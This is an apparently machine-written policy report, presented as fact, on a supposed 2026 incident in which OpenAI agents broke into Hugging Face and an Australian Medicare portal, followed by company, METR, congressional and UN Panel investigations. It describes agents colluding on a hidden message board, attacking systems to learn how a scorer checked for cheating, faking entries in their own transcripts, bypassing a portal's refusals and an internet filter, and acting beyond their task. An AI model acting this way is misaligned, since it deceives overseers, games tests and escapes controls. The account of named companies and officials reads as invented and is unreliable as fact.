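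OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, and the rest came out over the following seven weeks.

| Date | What became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI |
| 28 July | The agents had also used four accounts on other services | OpenAI |
| 29 July | Technical evidence from the victim's systems | Hugging Face |
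| 5 August | Agents had been leaving each other messages since May | OpenAI, at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI had missed warnings, and about 700 agents had joined the attack | OpenAI and the researchers it had invited |
| By 9 September | Agents had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website | Independent researchers |

At first outsiders had little information. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact dates of the attack. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, outside researchers could not fully assess how the failure had happened without more information from OpenAI. The first explanation of the agents' motive was also incomplete. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models had broken in to get the solutions to their test.

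### OpenAI's report on itself

OpenAI could see all its surviving records and decided for itself what to publish. The most useful part of its 37-page report is a list of warnings that its staff missed. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

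These admissions are credible because they harm OpenAI, but the report's reassurances deserve more caution. For example, OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, but CrowdStrike was also assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, so it was hardly disinterested.

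Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's report left out the instructions it gave the agents, any code, and the messages between agents that its staff had shown at the conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face had published a shorter report with lines of code and evidence from its systems, but it could see only what the agents did on its own systems. One of its investigators told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. Finding out why the agents were there required reading their reasoning, which OpenAI had.

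### The researchers OpenAI invited

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the other report of 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI paid no fee but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

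OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models had taken part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked, and whether its planned fixes would be enough.

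The researchers could describe these terms in outline, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. It let them quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had contained more than 100. In return, they could state on the first page whether OpenAI had made important cuts that the text did not acknowledge, and they wrote that it had not.

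The investigators worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left on an improvised message board, and from about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves or run the prototype, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

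The researchers obtained the 1,300 transcripts in stages. OpenAI first provided about 80, then about 200 more. On 3 August the researchers proposed a broader collection, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set because assembling the rest would take much longer. The researchers then tested how much they were missing by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the author of only three. They warned in their next draft that they might have missed important events. OpenAI ran a larger check, concluded that the researchers had seen roughly 30 percent of the activity, and invited them back to read about 1,200 transcripts.

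This time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection. If agents outside it had written 5 percent of all messages, there would be only about a 4 percent chance that a random sample of 100 included one or none of theirs. The collection was therefore probably close to complete for the main board, though individual transcripts had gaps. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test could not have shown whether the company had doctored both, but the researchers noticed no sign of that.

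Outsiders who depend on a company for evidence can evidently still tell when it has given them too little, provided they have a second set of records to compare. The warning in the draft probably also helped. OpenAI wanted credit for an independent investigation, and a published statement that the investigators had seen less than a third of the evidence would have undermined that credit.

### What the invited researchers added

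The researchers' most important correction was about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers that ExploitGym required. They attacked to find information about the automated scorer, in case it read their transcripts and failed them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

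The researchers' findings differ less from OpenAI's first explanation than press accounts suggested. The researchers had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' work in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or other agents' work as the main motive for about 30. The researchers had no time to check these classifications closely.

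They also established that the agents had organised themselves. About 1,200 used the main board, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the others. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but nearly all the agents active on the board at the time joined the attack.

For future investigators, the most worrying finding is that agents learned to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained entries that agents had successfully faked. All the fakes that the researchers found were small, obvious trials meant to fool the scorer, not people, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

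The three investigators could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. These agents made mistakes, once overlooking a large amount of data, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. METR concedes that it might not have noticed if the model had lied.

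The researchers could not ask why staff let the tests continue in June, or who decided to resume them on 7 July. They also could not establish whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone else. METR had said in an earlier proposal, reported by The Decoder, that a thorough investigation would need staff interviews, complete records, the ability to run every model involved and a way to search the training data. At OpenAI, its team got interviews and nearly complete records for about a week of activity, but no access to the main model or its training data.

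### Investigators OpenAI had not invited

An investigation's agreed scope can leave out incidents like the one on the German website. Researchers with no access to OpenAI found nearly 20,000 posts there from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks. They suggested that the company had known by June and cut the agents off. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised these claims with OpenAI and asked why it had not disclosed the matter. The posts were public, but only OpenAI could confirm from its logs who had written them.

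Blumenthal also cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had limited the outside researchers to one week of data. They formally had eighteen days of data, but almost every transcript they read dated from 7 July or later, so the complaint was fair in practice. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused the researchers anything and whether it had given them data on the German site. He also demanded a list of all similar incidents, because an employee had told *Time* that they had been happening inside the company for a while.

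Other members of Congress had been asking questions since July. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI about the security of its testing. Representative Greg Casar asked for the logs. OpenAI's 31 August reply referred him to its conference talk, its blog and the outside researchers' assessment. Casar called the reply insufficient because it did not include the logs. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation through a subcommittee he chairs. According to the Deccan Chronicle, he accused OpenAI of redacting important details and recklessly continuing its tests, and gave it until 1 October to provide documents and answer 16 questions.

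A single member of Congress can only request information, while a committee can subpoena it, though few committees have staff who could make sense of a thousand agent transcripts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can also demand documents. An official confirmed to Reuters in September that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. However, its investigation is limited to whether a company broke those laws, and it normally keeps its evidence confidential unless it brings a case. Hugging Face also reported the breach to law enforcement, and several state attorneys general took an interest.

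| Investigator | Who admitted it | Records | Control over publication | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Needed no permission | All its own | OpenAI | Security and training both failed, and staff missed warnings |
| Hugging Face | Needed no permission | Its own systems | Hugging Face | What the intruder did there |
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI | Message board, about 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Agents cooperated, mainly to fool the scorer |
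| Finders of the German posts | Nobody | Public web pages | The researchers | Agents had communicated elsewhere for weeks |
| Senate subcommittee | Needs no consent | Answers to questions, with subpoenas possible | The subcommittee | Hawley called OpenAI reckless when he opened the probe |
| FTC and law enforcement | Need no consent | What they can demand by law | Mostly confidential before a case | Still investigating in September |

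The investigators who had published detailed findings by September had no power to compel evidence. Those with that power, including the EU's AI Office, were still asking questions.

### Australia's Medicare portal

The Australian government had legal authority over the computers that an OpenAI agent entered, but it learned of the intrusion only twelve weeks later. On 18 June the agent was looking up public spending on medicines for an internal test when it came to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal refused some of the agent's requests, and that the agent bypassed the refusal and opened non-public files. OpenAI found that these held aggregate statistics and internal file names, and saw no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

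OpenAI discovered the incident in August, during a review of its models' past behaviour begun after the Hugging Face breach. On 10 September it emailed the Australian government at a public address for such disclosures. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI said it had spent the intervening time "validating and investigating the facts". This defence has some merit, because a hasty notice can accuse the wrong agent or cause needless alarm. But a provisional warning in August would have let Australia secure its logs and fix the vulnerability a month earlier.

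The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public later in September. The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI incidents and to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, helped with the forensic work. OpenAI's agents had also visited the websites of three other Australian public bodies, but after the first checks the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said these visits appeared entirely normal. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. Biometric Update reported that the government's later review found the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data, which matched OpenAI's account.

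OpenAI moved slowly, and emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) revealed delays in Canberra too. The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

Australian investigators could examine the portal, but OpenAI held the agent's instructions and reasoning, and said it was providing technical information. Australian law prohibits breaking into computers, but in a criminal case prosecutors would probably need to show what somebody at OpenAI intended or knew, which a server log in Canberra cannot establish. A parliamentary committee can summon people within Australia but has little power over employees in San Francisco.

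### The UN's trade agency

UNCTAD had even less information. OpenAI told the agency that an OpenAI model had targeted UNCTADstat, the agency's public statistics site, more than 16,000 times between April and June. Arete News reports that the model compromised no confidential information and did not disrupt the service. OpenAI disclosed this days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that technology companies should not make the decisions about powerful AI alone.

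Sixteen thousand requests over three months is about one every eight minutes. Statistics sites get a lot of automated traffic from researchers and search engines, so UNCTAD could easily have mistaken these requests for ordinary use. Its logs might have shown them, but probably not that the requests came from an AI model that had gone beyond its instructions.

Unlike Australia, UNCTAD has no police force and no legislature that can summon a company, which helps explain why it responded by calling for mandatory reporting. With such a rule, UNCTAD would have learned of the incident sooner, but it would still have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the model was trying to do. The incident did little damage, and a rule that covered every unwanted request to a public website would produce more notices than agencies could review. Reporting rules therefore need a threshold, but often only the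 developer will know whether an incident crosses it.

### Breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Biometric Update reports that a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. The breach involving Google's Gemini happened while an outside laboratory was testing the model, so the laboratory could also have noticed it. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, identified a separate incident involving OpenAI's models, according to Casar's first letter to the company.

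Anthropic's breaches had begun months before anyone outside the company heard of them. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because the Hugging Face breach had prompted it to search its records, and Anthropic may have had a similar reason to look. If so, one victim's public report in July did more to uncover other incidents than any official inquiry. The number of breaches a company discloses also partly reflects how hard it searched, so ranking developers by that number would penalize those that searched most carefully.

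### For and against invited investigation

Speed is a strong argument for inviting outsiders. METR and Redwood Research published 28 days after agreeing terms with OpenAI, while ICAO needed three months for its first report on flight 007 and national air accident investigations usually take a year or more. The researchers also knew to test whether the set of transcripts was complete, which a government inspector who subpoenaed the same transcripts might not have thought to do. OpenAI gave them raw chains of thought, which developers rarely show to anyone, and less restricted versions of its model to use in the analysis. Platformer pointed out that no American law required OpenAI to reveal this much.

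The case against is that the developer sets the terms. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions and controlled what the researchers could publish. It could also have refused to invite anyone. METR's team worried that a harsh report would discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next incident. METR admits that this worry affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not face this pressure, because its access would not depend on an invitation.

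An invited report can also make it easier for the company to avoid other questions. The researchers had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so they did not clear its managers of anything. OpenAI still cited their assessment as part of its answer when Casar asked for the logs. Readers who miss the paragraph about scope could easily assume that the researchers examined these subjects and found no problems.

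The arrangement worked well for questions about how the agents behaved, which OpenAI's own engineers also wanted answered. It produced nothing about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, details of which might embarrass particular managers or help someone suing the company. The public knows about those decisions only because OpenAI chose to describe them. Compulsory access would matter most for such decisions, since a subpoena can obtain internal messages and require the people who wrote them to testify.

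Even with a subpoena, investigators cannot obtain reasoning that a model never wrote down. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and disclosed that it was "less monitorable" than before. He wrote that safety researchers, including some whom OpenAI had relied on for the Hugging Face investigation, had warned that technical changes in Astra could make similar investigations harder. Investigators would still have the agents' actions and messages to each other. But in July Hugging Face had a record of most of the actions on its own servers, and could not tell from it what the agents were trying to achieve.

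## The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach and its effects

The UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach, published on 21 September 2026, is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether an international body without enforcement power can influence an AI developer. The Panel could not demand OpenAI's records or tell the company what to do, and nobody had a duty to reply. OpenAI changed its conduct several times between August and the end of September, but the dates rule out most of the credit the Panel might be given for those changes.

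### How the UN Panel works

The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. According to its *FAQ*, the Panel's main task is an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It may also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and write thematic briefs when it thinks an issue needs one. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which also has no regulatory powers. It is a forum where governments discuss the annual report with companies, researchers and campaigners.

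The Panel's work must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Panel can describe how aviation handles incident reports, for example, but it cannot tell governments to require the same of AI developers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works under a similar rule.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the Panel's 40 seats in the autumn of 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 candidates for their expertise, also considering gender, region and discipline, and no more than two could share a nationality. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against. Guterres said the Panel would let all countries discuss AI "on an equal footing", Euronews (2026) reported. In March the members elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria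 Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The UN Panel's members serve as individuals, and the UN does not review or approve their findings, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The Panel can therefore publish quickly and criticise whom it likes, but governments can more easily ignore a text they never agreed to.

The resolution left much of the Panel's procedure open. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a meeting of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest and preparing reports.

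Ressa told reporters that the Panel's first report, in July, included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The Panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) promised thematic briefs on developments as they arose. The first brief came out 26 days after the reports by OpenAI and METR, as an "advance unedited version" that the Panel expects to update. That was fast for a committee of 40 and left little time for outside experts to check the text. The *FAQ* does not describe how members review a brief before publication.

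### What the Panel found

The Panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, presented the breach as a case of misalignment, in which a capable system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what its user wants. Passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* explain why the Panel considers this harder to fix than an ordinary error. Making an AI system more capable usually helps when it gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge, but if it has the wrong goal, it becomes better at pursuing that goal. In the Panel's account, OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test and hide the evidence, and getting onto the internet was a step towards that.

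The Panel traced such goals to training. Developers reward a model for high scores, and the model may learn to get them in ways nobody intended (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering).

In the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could together lead to loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. These are a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together that summer in a real system rather than a laboratory. People stopped the agents in this case, but the Panel warned that this does not guarantee they could stop more capable ones.

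The Panel also criticised OpenAI's security, finding failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, and the response to warnings. The press release describes the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but the problem with training as the more serious concern. Since neither training nor technical controls work perfectly, the Panel favoured several layers of protection, so that a single failure would not let agents escape.

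The brief describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage serious risks, and offers their methods, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments and companies. The Panel noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is an argument for sharing reports across borders. Qinghua Lu, a member who specialises in AI engineering, cautioned that methods from other industries may not be enough for agents that are harder to monitor.

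The Panel was hesitant about liability. It acknowledged that lawsuits can make those responsible for unsafe activity bear some of its costs, and that insurers can give companies a reason to be careful. But it thought applying liability and insurance to advanced AI raised hard questions about what caused a loss, what counts as reasonable care, and who would pay for damage too large for one company to cover.

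The Panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It reported that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. On the day of publication, several members criticised apocalyptic language about AI, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about those extrapolations.

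The press release was less carefully worded, and many journalists picked up its claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reported that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of the technology, although the brief contained no recommendations. Many people who heard about the brief will therefore think the Panel demanded something of AI developers.

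### A report without its own evidence

The Panel lists its sources as the disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation, and wider research. It does not claim to have examined logs or interviewed anyone at OpenAI. dpa-AFX reported that the brief gave figures of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had published the same figures in August, taking them from records that OpenAI supplied. Apart from what Hugging Face saw on its own systems, nearly everything the Panel knew about the breach came originally from OpenAI, the company responsible for it.

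The brief therefore adds little confirmation of the facts. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10 percent chance that the published account contains a serious error. If the Panel would catch one in five such errors by reading the documents, its endorsement reduces that chance only to

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 8.2 percent

If the Panel could search the logs and question staff, it might catch four in five errors. Its endorsement would then reduce the chance of an error to 2.2 percent. The Panel's members could be equally expert and honest with or without this access.

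Gaps in the Panel's sources also limited its brief. METR had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the Panel had detailed independent material on the agents and almost none on the staff who supervised them. Anyone writing from these sources would probably explain the agents' behaviour at length and the managers' decisions briefly, even with no wish to protect the company.

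Five researchers connected with Umeå University in Sweden had complained of a similar problem in July. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the Panel had warned about developers assessing their own systems but then relied on developers' evidence for many of its claims about what AI can do. They wanted the Panel to explain how it corrected for this. The question was more pressing for the brief because the evidence came from a developer describing its own failure.

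In the Panel's defence, its job is to analyse existing research. The OpenAI and METR reports came to nearly 130 pages of difficult technical material, and the Panel's July report had found that many governments lack the expertise to evaluate frontier models themselves. Even if every fact in the brief was already public, it was useful because it could give an official in a small ministry an explanation of the breach written by neither OpenAI nor a competitor.

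### Whether the brief spares the company

Three of the same researchers published the sharpest criticism on 6 October. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the Panel had presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They said OpenAI had given its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so the agents did what they had been built to do when they took a harmful shortcut. They also questioned why the Panel had chosen this incident for its first brief. They thought the Panel had treated the breach as an example of a new kind of risk from agents and so avoided the more ordinary question of who had built the system and what incentive they had to secure it.

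Tucker and colleagues also objected to the brief's language. The Panel blamed "agent activity" for the failure of Artifactory, a software storage system, which makes it sound as though no person was involved. It also wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of going without a reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues regard agents' text as plausible output given their training and instructions, and think it is a mistake to read intentions into it.

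Others had made this complaint before the brief appeared. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticised a popular blog post that compared the agents to a civilisation and one of them to Alexander the Great. She thought such stories distracted from the warnings that people at OpenAI had failed to act on. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had found the same fault in the Panel's July report, whose definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. He noted a better view in one passage of the report, which identified decisions about design and deployment as the main causes of harm.

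The Panel anticipated part of this in a note in the brief, where it explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Tucker and colleagues quote the note but complain that the Panel does not keep to it.

The Panel mostly tries to explain why the agents behaved as they did, while its critics ask who is responsible. If bad training caused the behaviour, OpenAI is still responsible, because it did the training. Bengio's three conditions also support the critics. If a breach requires all three, OpenAI could have prevented this one by securing the environment, however badly the training had gone. Engineers also knew more about how to secure the environment than how to fix the other two conditions.

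The critics go too far in claiming that the system did not fail at all. METR found that many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but carried on anyway. People can find this worrying without believing that agents have minds. If a company repaired only its network, its agents would still look for a way around the next barrier.

But the critics are right about the emphasis, and it matters for the brief's influence because an international body that largely agrees with a company's own account puts little new pressure on that company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) had already explained the breach in much the same terms. Its section on causes covers misalignment in training, reward hacking and difficult tasks without a safe way out, as well as gaps in safeguards.

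Tucker and colleagues would rather rely on liability, and some lawyers agree that the law should focus on the company. At a discussion for the US Congress on 13 October, the former FTC official Aaron Rieke said, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith 2026, *Panel*). To win a negligence case, a claimant generally must prove that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a legally recognised injury.

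The speakers also warned that existing law does not give simple answers in every case, for example when nobody intended what an agent did. The Panel's doubts about liability were therefore reasonable. A court could settle some of them by finding out what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June, when they let a suspicious test continue, and on 7 July, when they resumed testing, but the Panel had no way to find this out.

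### Independence from companies and governments

Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed (2026) reported in the Byline Times article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts. These ties do not show that anyone softened the brief, and the evidence available to the Panel is a simpler explanation for its treatment of OpenAI. But readers cannot rule out bias without knowing which members had which interests.

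The Panel requires its members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected that the Panel's report contained no declarations by individual members. They listed models the Panel could follow. The European Medicines Agency has a public database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them.

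A conflict of interest can also work against the company under examination. Panel member Joelle Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, and Google could gain from a report critical of its competitor OpenAI. But Google had disclosed a breach of its own and would have to follow any stricter rules that resulted. The Panel's members come from several backgrounds besides academia, and it would lose useful knowledge if it excluded everyone from industry. It could instead publish the declarations and have members stand aside when their employer or a direct competitor is involved.

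Governments and private donors pay for the Panel's work. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. They found no figures for the donations and no stated conditions, but added that this is not evidence that the donors control the Panel. They proposed that donors pay into a common fund, so that nobody could link one government's money to a particular report.

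The critics also wanted to separate the Panel from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims and coordinates the Panel's secretariat. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, member states had earlier been unwilling to give that office the job. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. This position and the rule that the UN does not approve findings answer the worry that governments might edit the Panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. Neither explains how the Panel chooses its subjects, which was one of the critics' main questions. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, disclosed with her co-authors that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel.

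These doubts matter less because OpenAI did not dispute the facts in the brief. It could hardly have done so, since it had published or supplied most of them.

### OpenAI's changes before and after the brief

The table lists the brief and the main decisions and events around it. The third column shows the reason the company or press reports gave for each change.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Stated reason for the change | Days from the brief |
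|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models | The Hugging Face breach | 34 before |
| From 12 September | Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it | A call by Anthropic's chief executive to control the pace of AI development | Up to 9 before |
| 14 September | The UN human rights chief wrote to AI developers | No change of conduct | 7 before |
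| 21 September | The UN Panel published its brief | No change of conduct | 0 |
| 23 September | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council | No change of conduct | 2 after |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused most other training and testing of its most capable models with tools | Further incidents involving its agents | Up to 4 after |
| 28 September | The press reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | 7 after |

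The brief cannot have caused the first pause, which OpenAI announced more than a month earlier. The OpenAI and METR reports also came out eight days after that announcement. METR's researchers were already working with OpenAI and might have influenced the decision, but OpenAI had also known since 20 July that its agents had attacked another company. The pause was short, and OpenAI had restarted its largest planned training run by 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

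The promises about outside evaluators also came before the brief. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Nine days later, the Panel included independent scrutiny among the options it described, so someone who read the brief first could easily think the companies had followed its advice. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) pointed out that the companies were calling for external checks while developing private oversight systems, which left open who would regulate them.

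A company can also act because it expects a report, as the theory of anticipation predicts. OpenAI might have wanted to look responsible before the world's leaders met in New York in late September. But that meeting, the letter from the UN human rights chief and the invitation to the Security Council would all have given it the same reason to act. Even if UN pressure had some effect, it would be hard to attribute that effect to the Panel in particular.

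OpenAI announced the second pause within four days of the brief, but two press reports describe it as a reaction to the behavior of OpenAI's own agents. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the decision to 20 September, the day before the brief came out, after an agent in training had bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents that summer involving American government websites.

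The brief may still have affected how much work OpenAI paused. The company stopped most of its work with tool-using models, not just the training run in which the filter had failed. Altman had appeared before the Security Council only days earlier, and the attention on the company may have made a broad pause easier for its managers to justify. Only they know whether anyone mentioned the Panel when they discussed the pause.

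Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had failed internal safety tests. OpenAI would have had reason to test the model even without the Panel's brief. After three months of breaches, it also had an obvious commercial reason not to release a model that exceeded its instructions.

The Panel is not allowed to make recommendations, so there are none to compare with later changes in developers' conduct. It described options that safety researchers and companies had been discussing for years. If OpenAI adopts one of them, nobody will be able to tell whether it got the idea from the Panel.

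The effect of an order is much easier to trace. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used its export-control powers to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, so the reason for the shutdown doesn't have to be inferred from its timing. The models stayed off for 18 days, until the government reversed the decision. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues mention this as an example of reckless government discretion, and a badly founded order can do harm.

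### How others have used the brief

The quickest response came from inside the UN, where Guterres issued a strong statement of support on the day of publication and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel. That gave OpenAI an opportunity to answer the brief but did not require it to. The same day, 22 countries called for AI to remain under human control. They were probably not reacting to the brief, since governments usually negotiate such declarations in advance, but the brief gave them a scientific text to cite.

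American legislators had acted much earlier. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as a reason for it. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) explains that the bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, would require independent audits and incident reports. Its sponsors had released a draft in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had also sent OpenAI their questions before the Panel published.

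OpenAI's admission was enough for these legislators. An international finding is more useful when a company denies what happened or a government has no other reliable account, but OpenAI did not deny the Hugging Face breach, and Washington had another reliable account of it.

Insurers and courts would need more detail than the brief contains. *When AI Goes Rogue* (December 2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that a typical cyber policy covers a victim such as Hugging Face whether the intruder is a person or a program. The developer's own cover is less certain. Its cyber policy may pay only if the facts meet the policy's definition of a "system failure", and its policy for professional errors will generally require someone to allege that the company did something wrong. An insurer assessing such a claim would want to know which precautions OpenAI had skipped and who had approved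 that. The brief's account of how training can produce bad goals would be more useful for pricing future policies, because it suggests that other developers' agents may have the same fault.

In 2027, the Panel's work will also feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's digital policy agreement, and the Global Dialogue will hold its next session in New York. Governments could use the brief at that session to agree on common rules for reporting incidents. Any effect on OpenAI would then depend on whether those governments were willing to enforce the rules against an American company, and the US government opposed the Panel's appointment.

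## What an international investigation of an AI incident would need

The UN Panel had to write its brief from documents that others had chosen to publish. To gather their own evidence, investigators would need help from the developer, its home government and the victim, any of whom could refuse.

Suppose a company in California is testing how well an AI agent built on an unreleased model can hack. The agent gets onto the internet, breaks into Kenya's land registry and corrupts thousands of title records. The registry closes for six days while staff restore a backup. Nobody is injured, but the repairs and delayed property sales cost about $40 million. Kenyan technicians can see that the intruder used rented servers at a cloud company, but they do not know that it was an AI agent.

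### Deciding that the incident is international

Someone first has to recognise that this is more than an ordinary hack. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, proposed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor asks these questions in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude the subject, as they often do for military uses?
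3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a scale of 1 to 5?
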